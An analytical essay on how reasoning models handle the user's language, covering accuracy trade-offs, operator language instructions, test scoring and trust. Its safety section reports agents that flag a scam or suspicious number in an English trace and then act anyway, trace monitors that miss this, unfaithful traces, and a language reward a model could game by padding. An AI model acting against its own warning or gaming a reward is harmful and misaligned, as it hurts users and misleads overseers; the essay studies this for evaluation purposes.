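In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in one of eight languages. They scored the reasoning trace and the answer separately.

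Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, never reasoned in Arabic. Yet for each of the eight languages, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language, even on the hardest problems.

On the easiest Swahili problems, R1-Distill 7B wrote 89.9% of its reasoning traces and 85.3% of its answers in Swahili, but solved only 4.5% of the problems. On the next level, both language percentages fell below 2% and accuracy rose to 35.7%, although the problems were harder. The model apparently switched to English, or perhaps Chinese, and then solved the problems more often. Telugu showed the same pattern. Safety testers who measure language fidelity on simple requests may therefore overestimate it for long or complicated ones, at least with small reasoning models.

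*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that models still reason mainly in English for most prompt languages, whatever the language's script or the amount of text available in it. In several training experiments from 2026, making models reason in the prompt's language still lowered accuracy. In *LANG* (2026), prompting raised Qwen2.5-3B's language consistency on one test from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. The paper's training method, which gives the model hints in each language, reaches near-perfect consistency and eases the trade-off with accuracy. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) added a language reward like DeepSeek's to its training and found that accuracy fell, most of all in lower-resource languages. Starting the trace with a word such as "Sawa" ("Okay" in Swahili) lowered accuracy much less.

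Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from formatting. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, which the base models never did. The released versions do so on about 98% of traces. An earlier version left out the requested answer line in 70.2% of cases, so its accuracy score mainly reflected that omission. An early run also scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on the same questions in English, but this doesn't show that the model reasons better in English, because the language of the question changed along with the language of the trace. A fair test changes only the language of the trace and keeps the question and the language of the answer the same.

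The most encouraging result for Swahili is from November 2026. Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, started from a 14-billion-parameter model with extra training in 20 African languages. They taught it to explain school mathematics in Swahili and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.25\, R_{\text{Swahili}} + 0.5\, R_{\text{correct}})$$

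$R_{\text{Swahili}}$ measures how closely the explanation's letter and word sequences match those of a reference solution in Swahili. This is harder to exploit than DeepSeek's measure, the share of words in the target language, which a model could raise by padding its trace with irrelevant words in that language.

The finished model solved 79.2% of 250 problems. GPT-4o got 68.0% under the same rules, partly because it wrote answers like "$18" where the scorer accepted only "18". GPT-4o scored 78.8% in an earlier study that used a prompt chosen to suit it, so the two models are probably about equally accurate. Two Swahili-speaking members of the research team compared the solutions without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred GPT-4o's overall. Still, developers can train a fairly small model to reason in Swahili at a useful level. Lundin and colleagues contrast this result with an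 earlier attempt on Qwen2.5-7B, which kept the model's reasoning in Swahili but cut its accuracy from 14.0% to below 4%.

So the trade-off still exists in 2026, though good training in the language can make it small on easy problems. None of these experiments forced the strongest closed models of late 2026 to reason in Swahili or Telugu, and the trade-off could be much smaller for them.

### What the trace tells a safety tester

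Suppose a Swahili-speaking user asks an agent to send a customer a fake link. The agent writes in English that the link is probably a scam, sends it anyway, and reports in Swahili that it has delivered the message. A reader who knows only Swahili sees an ordinary confirmation. The joint test's annotators had the whole trajectory, so they could catch this if they could read the English steps.

*ACTR* (2026) documents a closely related failure in reasoning models. When a harmful prompt is in a lower-resource language, the model may identify the danger in its English trace but still give an unsafe answer in the user's language. The researchers replaced these traces with traces from the same prompts in English, and attacks succeeded about as often. This suggests that the models reasoned adequately about safety but failed to act on that reasoning when they wrote the answer. A monitor that checked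 only for a warning in the trace would have passed many of these unsafe replies.

A trace in perfect Swahili could be misleading too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short and inserted errors into them to see whether the answers changed. The models relied on their traces more in some languages than in others. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models could often solve school arithmetic with little or no trace, though much less so on harder problems. The trace is therefore useful evidence about how a model reached an answer, but never a complete record, and it is probably least informative on easy requests, including the many harmful ones that need little reasoning.

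DeepSeek's safety reward grades R1's reasoning as well as its answer, but R1 is optimised for English and Chinese. If a developer makes such a model reason in Swahili, the safe behaviour it learned in English traces may not carry over. The losses in mathematics make this plausible but don't prove it, because recognising a scam is much easier than solving a competition problem. The Greek researchers' control would test this by giving a model the same harmful Swahili requests, requiring Swahili answers, and changing only the language of the trace.

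For one narrow safety task, explaining in the user's language costs almost nothing. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, built a filter from Llama 3.1 8B that labels a user's prompt safe or unsafe and explains why. Part of its training reward was for writing the explanation in the prompt's language. Yang and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, check whether each sentence of the explanation was coherent and faithful to the prompt:

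| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations in the prompt's language | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentences the judge accepted | 87.4% | 80.6% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 89.0% |

The Hindi figure is impressive because MrGuard's training data included no Hindi. But in Arabic the judge rejected almost one sentence in five, so a high match rate doesn't make an explanation reliable. The match rates cover only these five languages, although the filter also handled Swahili prompts in the same test set.

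Without the language reward, MrGuard wrote its explanations mostly in English. Its F1 score, which falls when a filter misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones, was 0.28 and 0.17 points higher on two test sets and 0.41 points lower on a third. The average over the three sets is practically the same with and without the reward, though Yang and colleagues describe the reward as causing a marginal loss of accuracy. Any loss is much smaller than in mathematics, probably because a short explanation of why a prompt is offensive is much easier to write than a long proof.

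### Who needs to read the trace

One position is that English reasoning is fine as long as the answer is in the user's language and faithful to the reasoning. CURE-Med, a 2026 method for medical questions that Lundin and colleagues discuss, takes this approach, rewarding language consistency only in the final answer. The main argument for it is accuracy. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. Automatic monitors may also work better on English traces, since judge models tended to be more lenient towards the same text in lower-resource languages. And if a model writes Telugu badly, a Telugu trace may be no easier for a Telugu speaker to follow than an English one.

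The opposing position is that the user and the local evaluator must be able to read everything the model writes. M-Thinker, another recent method that Lundin and colleagues describe, gives a reward only if both the reasoning and the answer pass a language check. Readers can't tell from a final answer whether the model misunderstood the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* also found that models sometimes make errors when they translate a question into English, errors they would probably avoid by reasoning in the original language. A reader would need to know both languages to spot such a mistake in the trace, so a user who knows only Swahili would miss it.

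English reasoning seems the better choice when someone can check the result without the trace, as with a program that passes its tests or a sum with a known answer, or when a chat service never displays the trace. Reasoning in the user's language is worth some loss of accuracy when the user needs to follow the steps, as a pupil does when learning a method. The same applies when a person has to approve an agent's plan before it moves money, or wants to challenge a filter's decision to block a message. In those cases the user needs an explanation that matches what the system did, and a fluent Swahili summary written afterwards may not match it.

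Local evaluators can deal with an English trace more easily than users can, because they can translate it after the test and keep the original beside it. They should not force the model to reason in Swahili for the annotators' benefit unless the product does so too. That would change the system under test, and a model that reasons worse might fail to complete a fraud and so appear safer.

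## A French-speaking user and an English-only instruction: trust and exceptions

The language of the prompt isn't always the right language for the reply. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) whose standing instruction is "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language". A user then writes in French.

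The operator may have been thinking only about tone and assumed that customers would write in English. In that case, the operator would want formal French here. Or the operator may want English whatever language the customer uses, perhaps because its staff review the conversations. Anthropic wants Claude to consider both possibilities and look for clues in the rest of the instructions. If they describe a school where French speakers practise English, Claude should reply in English. If they describe the front desk of a hotel in Lyon, formal French is the better guess.

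Where there are no clues, Anthropic suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages. It could answer a question about breakfast with "Le petit-déjeuner commence à sept heures" and then "Breakfast starts at seven o'clock". This works well for a short answer because both the guest and the manager can read it. It would be tiresome in a long billing dispute and worse on a phone line, where the caller would have to listen to everything twice.

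An operator can also remove the ambiguity, since Anthropic allows operators to stop users from changing the language Claude responds in. If the operator and the user really want different things, Claude should usually follow the operator, though not, for instance, when this would keep users from help they urgently need. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should assume that they may not be able to see the operator's instructions. These rules seem to justify at least one sentence of French even in an English-only service, such as "Je ne peux répondre qu'en anglais" ("I can only answer in English"). That is an inference, but an explanation in English wouldn't help someone who reads only French to look elsewhere.

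OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its GPT models, would probably lead to a similar reply. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The most relevant here is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command much like Anthropic's: developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and writes that GPT should follow the letter and the spirit of its instructions, cover all the readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. For the French guest, GPT could therefore reply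 in two languages or ask one short question in French.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Anthropic's French example is more useful because either reading of the instruction could be right. But published rules are weak evidence of how a model behaves, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

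A strict fidelity test that requires every line to be in the prompt language can mark a model down for giving the two-language reply its developer recommends, because half of that reply is in English.

### Deciding which language to expect

Suppose a Swahili test has 80 ordinary questions, 10 requests to translate a sentence into English and 10 questions that end with "answer in English". One model always replies in the right language, and another replies to all 100 prompts in Swahili. By the usual definition, the first model's language fidelity is 80% and the second's is 100%, even though the second used the wrong language for 20 prompts.

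Testers can avoid this by deciding on the expected language of each prompt before they run the test. For prompt $i$, let $M_i$ be the languages that the reply must contain, $A_i$ the languages that it may contain, and $L_i$ the languages that it does contain. The reply passes if

$$M_i \subseteq L_i \subseteq A_i$$

For an ordinary Swahili question, both $M_i$ and $A_i$ contain only Swahili, so the rule is the same as before. Borrowed words and names don't count as another language. For the French guest, the reply must contain French and may contain English. The table applies the rule to other cases.

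| Situation | Example | Must contain | May also contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous operator instruction | "Formal English", French-speaking user | French | English |
| Clear operator instruction | English whatever the user writes, French-speaking user | English | French, to explain the restriction |
| Translation | A Swahili speaker wants a letter put into French | French | Swahili, for notes |
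| Language practice | An English speaker wants to practise ordering food in Hindi | Hindi | English, for corrections |
| User's own instruction | A question in Hindi ends with "answer in English" | English | – |
| Mixed prompt | "Mera refund kab aayega? Maine order last week cancel kiya tha." | Hindi | English |
| Quoted text | A Swahili speaker pastes an English message and asks if it is a scam | Swahili | English, for quotations |
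| Second language | A user writes in halting English | English | Another language, only to offer it |

For translation requests, the rule doesn't say which part of the reply should be in which language, so a Swahili letter with French notes around it would pass. Annotators should therefore label the requested text and the surrounding comments separately.

Live interpreting reverses the usual rule, because the output should be in the language of the person who will read or hear it. Anthropic mentions deployments in which Claude translates between its user and another person. If a Japanese-speaking tenant uses Claude to talk to a Portuguese-speaking landlord, the landlord's messages arrive in Portuguese and the tenant needs them in Japanese, so a model that replied in the language of the latest message would be wrong every time.

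When a prompt includes quoted text, the user's own question should determine the language of the reply, however short the question is. A tester who runs language-identification software on the whole prompt will get this wrong, because the software will label a prompt with one line of Swahili above a long English email as English. The email might also contain the words "please reply in English". Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information and to follow instructions from the people it works for, so a user who asks in Swahili for a summary should get one in Swahili. If the user wants a draft reply to the email, English makes more sense.

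Web pages that a model finds can cause the same confusion. *GPT-5 ignores explicit language instructions*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an assistant that replied in German to an English question about semester dates, although the developer had told it to detect the language of the latest message and use only that. The assistant had searched a website with much of its text in German. The developer suspected this was the cause, though an older model had worked correctly with the same set-up. One report can't establish the cause, but a tester could check by asking the same question twice, once with a German page and once with an English translation of it.

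Another forum post, *Gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2025-06-03 is not able to give the answers in correct language*, shows why a test also has to specify which message determines the reply language. The user asked the chatbot in German whether it could speak German, and it said yes in German. The user then asked in English for the capital of France, and it answered in German. The developer treated this as an error because the model had been instructed to consider only the current message. Without that instruction the case is less clear, since a person who had just agreed to speak German might also have continued in German. The language of the user's latest full sentence is probably the best default, as long as a stray "merci" or "ok" doesn't count as a switch.

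The Hindi-English prompt in the table is the hardest to score. Its author evidently reads some English, so a reply entirely in English does less harm than it would to someone who wrote only in Hindi, and some testers might accept it. Annotators should record the reply's script as well as its language, because a person who types Hindi in Latin letters may be slow to read Devanagari.

A message in imperfect English should still get an English reply. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian had guessed the user's native language from their style, but even a correct guess wouldn't make Russian the right choice. People write in a second language to practise, or because a colleague will read the answer. The model can use simpler English and offer to switch languages. The same applies when stored history shows that a user usually writes in French, because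 they may one day ask for something in English. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's new guidance on context as using what the model knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. By that standard, the model should answer the English request in English.

Some of these judgments are debatable, so two fluent speakers should independently record the expected reply language for each prompt before either sees a reply. Testers could then report separately on the prompts where the speakers disagree. It would also help to score ordinary prompts and exceptions separately, so that readers can distinguish a model that replies in languages users didn't choose from one that is bad at following instructions about language.

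### Does switching reduce trust?

Kenya's institute recommends fidelity partly to protect user trust, writing that Model B's English replies and English tool steps "introduced inconsistencies and disrupted user trust". The joint test had annotators but no users, so the claim about trust is the institute's judgment of how Swahili speakers would react.

That judgment deserves some weight because the annotators were fluent in Swahili, and the institute points out that East Africans use the language for health, education and banking, where an unexpected change of language could well make people uneasy. But the annotators could also read English, unlike many of the people they had in mind.

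In the institute's tests, Seah and colleagues had annotators rate comprehensibility, defined as whether the output was clear and coherent, with no gibberish. In Swahili, Model B scored 100%, although about a quarter of its replies were wholly or partly in English. An English answer can be coherent and still useless to someone who reads only Swahili. The institute also writes that switching languages undermined clarity, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score for clear output unless it meant clarity for readers other than the annotators.

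Two other features of the test make the annotators a poor stand-in for users. They read the whole trajectory, including tool steps that a finished product might hide. Model B was also the less safe agent, so users would have had good reason to distrust it even if its Swahili had been flawless.

A bilingual user and a user who reads only Swahili would probably react differently to an English reply. The bilingual user may find it mildly annoying, or may even prefer it for a technical question. The Swahili reader can't judge the reply because they can't read it. An average trust score across both groups would not describe either group accurately.

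To test this directly, researchers would recruit both groups and show them the same answers entirely in Swahili, entirely in English, or switching language halfway, with only the language changed. They would ask people to explain each answer in their own words, then ask whether they would act on it and use the service again. Some of the answers should be wrong, because trust helps people only when the answer is right, and a sudden switch into English is useful if it makes someone double-check bad advice.

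Such a study would need a lot of people. Suppose 70% of users would return to a service that kept to Swahili, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. At the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

people, or over 1,000 for the three versions, and twice that if the researchers want separate results for the two groups.

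Research on whether patients trust a doctor who speaks their language would be only indirect evidence, because such a doctor often shares their background too, and patients don't expect a doctor to change language mid-sentence. Until someone runs a test like the one above with real users, the claim that switching erodes trust remains a reasonable guess, especially for people who can't read the second language.

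### Warnings, refusals and crisis messages

The harm from an unreadable message is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the system. What the user loses depends on what the message said.

A warning gives the user a chance to stop an action or put it right. South Korea's institute found that agents in the joint test sometimes warned against a task and then carried it out. For example, an agent might tell a Swahili speaker, in English, that a phone number looks suspicious, and then send 5,000 shillings to it. A user who understood the warning could immediately ask the payment company to reverse the transfer, but one who didn't might not find out until the money was gone.

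A user who can't read a refusal, as with gpt-oss-20b's fixed English refusals, may not realise that the job isn't done. This mistake can be serious even when the request was harmless. If someone asks a bank's chatbot to block a stolen card and it replies in English that it can't and that they should phone the bank, they may believe that the card is blocked.

In a crisis, a reply in a language the user can't read costs them time and leaves them without instructions they need. Anthropic wants Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever there is a risk to human life, whatever the operator's instructions. The user can still read a phone number in a foreign-language reply, but may not know who will answer or how urgent it is to call. They won't understand advice such as "don't take any more tablets" at all. Someone with time to spare could paste the text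 into a translator, but relying on that in an emergency would be reckless.

If a message is about a risk to life, the reply should be required to include text in the user's language, even if the operator has asked for English only. Adding English makes sense when the model writes the user's language badly, because a garbled instruction could mislead the user and a relative or neighbour may be able to read the English version.

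Such failures would barely change an overall fidelity score. If 3 of 156 tasks called for a crisis message and the model wrote all three in the wrong language, its score would fall by less than two percentage points. Testers should report fidelity on crisis messages separately and use enough prompts to make the result meaningful.

### Different languages, different manner

A reply in another language may also differ in tone and in how critical it is. The best evidence is *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback, with roughly 5,000 for each pairing of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

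Anthropic had Claude label each conversation for 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction, and then looked for values that tended to appear together. This produced four scales:

- deference to what the user wants, against caution about risk
- warmth, against rigor
- depth, against brevity
- candor about uncertainty, against polished execution

People who write in Hindi may ask for different things than people who write in Russian, so Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

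Claude's responses varied most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite phrasing, jokes and praise for the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

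These are average tendencies. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The labels may also be biased. They came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, and Anthropic checked for bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages but couldn't rule it out. If Sonnet labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, for example, some of the measured difference comes from the labelling.

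Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. It has less training data in some languages, and the data may come from different kinds of writing. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) adds that the people whose feedback shapes these models are mostly English speakers. Some of the variation may be politeness, since languages have different conventions for giving criticism.

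In the joint test, South Korea's institute noticed that agents working in Korean often went ahead with a task, while in English they more often stopped to ask for clarification or confirmation. The institute thinks this may have contributed to the lower pass rates in Korean. When an agent is about to move a user's money, whether it asks first could matter more for safety than the language of its final message.

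Neither result shows what happens when the user writes in one language and the model replies in another. A Hindi speaker who gets an English reply might get the blunter feedback Claude tends to give in English, or the warmer tone it tends to use in Hindi. Anthropic could find out by having Claude answer the same Hindi requests in both languages and scoring the replies on its four scales. Anthropic also hasn't measured the effect on users, though it proposes interviewing them about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions.

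This complicates any study of trust that lets the model write its own replies. Suppose Hindi speakers trusted Claude less after it switched to English. They might dislike the switch or the reply's criticism of their business plan. If the criticism was correct, they trusted the more useful reply less.
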